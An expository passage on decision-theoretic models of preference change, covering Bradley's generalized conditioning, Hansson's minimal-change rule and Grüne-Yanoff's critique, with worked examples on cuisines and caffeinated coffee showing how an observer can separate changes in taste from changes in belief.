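In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2007) offers a Bayesian account of how such changes spread. (He is not the Bradley of the Bradley-Terry model.) His account builds on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a prospect is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. In one of Bradley's examples, a friend may invite him to lunch and will serve either takeaway pizza, which he likes, or homemade lasagne,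 which he can hardly eat. He is unsure whether to go. Then his wife reminds him that the friend served lasagne last time, which makes him certain of pizza, and the invitation becomes attractive even though he likes each dish as much as before.

In general, let A_1, A_2, … be a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Write p and v for the agent's old probabilities and desirabilities, and q and w for the new ones. Bradley's rule, *generalized conditioning*, is

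w(X) = sum over i of [v(X and A_i) + w(A_i) − v(A_i)]·q(A_i given X).

New beliefs enter through q and new desires through w(A_i) − v(A_i). The rule applies when the agent's *conditional* preferences stay fixed. For example, someone who prefers white wine if the host serves fish, and red if the host serves meat, should prefer white on learning that there will be fish.

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares generalized conditioning with two narrower rules. The narrowest explains all changes by new information, the next also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change, and only generalized conditioning lets fundamental desires change too. The thesis in the title is the economist Gary Becker's proposal that fixed, universal tastes are enough to explain behavior in general.

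### When a single preference reverses

In *Preference change and conservatism* (2011), Till Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's account with a rival account by Sven Ove Hansson that does not use probabilities. Hansson represents preferences as a set of pairwise comparisons. On his account, an agent who adopts a new preference that conflicts with the old ones should restore consistency by changing as few comparisons as possible.

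Suppose someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three strict orders fit the new preference:

- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan (two comparisons change);
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi (two change);
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan (all three change).

Hansson's rule excludes the last order and leaves a tie between the others. Bradley's rule doesn't help, because it starts from new desirabilities for all three cuisines, and the problem is to choose them. Grüne-Yanoff therefore criticizes it as unrealistic and says it leaves out an important way in which preferences change. He also objects that it ignores relevant information, such as how similar the new preferences are to the old and which options the agent has never compared. Adding a measure of similarity may not solve this. One he tries, based on the total change in desirability,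 rates all three orders as equally close to the original.

He argues for changing preferences little because revising them takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of past reasoning, and plans and personal identity depend on some stability. Better reasons can still override this rule. For example, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, someone who comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan may have a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi as well.

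Both accounts are about how agents should revise their preferences, while an observer wants to know how an agent has probably revised them. The observer can work this out with a transition model. Suppose the three utilities were 2, 1 and 0, and each has since changed by an independent normal amount with variance 1. Once the observer learns that the agent now prefers Chinese food to Afghan, the first two orders have a probability of about 40 percent each and the third about 20 percent, in line with Hansson's ranking. If the changes for Afghan and Bangladeshi food have a correlation of 0.8, as a shared chef might suggest, the second order has a probability of nearly 90 percent. The drift covariance thus serves as a similarity measure, and the observer can estimate it from past changes.

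### Telling taste from belief

Pairwise choices alone usually can't separate a change in utility from a change in belief. Suppose an agent values a café's house blend at 3 if it has no caffeine and at 1 if it does, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it does. The blend's desirability is 0.7·3 + 0.3·1 = 2.4. This falls to 1.8 if the agent comes to dislike caffeine more and values the caffeinated blend at −1, or if the agent instead comes to think that the chance of caffeine is 60 percent. Every choice between the house blend and a drink without caffeine has the same probability in both cases.

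The observer can distinguish a change in taste from a change in belief by labeling the blend. If the agent's taste has changed, the blend labeled as caffeinated will lose to drinks it used to beat. If only the belief has changed, choices between labeled drinks will be the same as before, because the agent no longer has to guess whether the blend is caffeinated. This tests whether the agent's conditional preferences stayed fixed, as Bradley's rule requires.

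An observer could also use bets, asking whether the agent would rather win ten dollars if the blend contains caffeine or ten dollars if a coin lands heads. The answer depends on what the agent believes about the blend, and hardly at all on how the agent feels about caffeine. Bradley relies on a more general result by Ethan Bolker, who gave conditions under which an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of prospects determine the agent's probabilities exactly, and the desirabilities up to a choice of scale. A record of choices between tea and coffee covers far too few prospects to meet those conditions.

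Sometimes one event changes both a person's beliefs and their desires. Bradley mentions people who learn about the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily. They gain the same information as someone who reads about it, but the experience may also change what they want. If such a person later refuses a drink whose effects everyone at the table knows, the observer can infer that the person's desires have changed as well as their beliefs.
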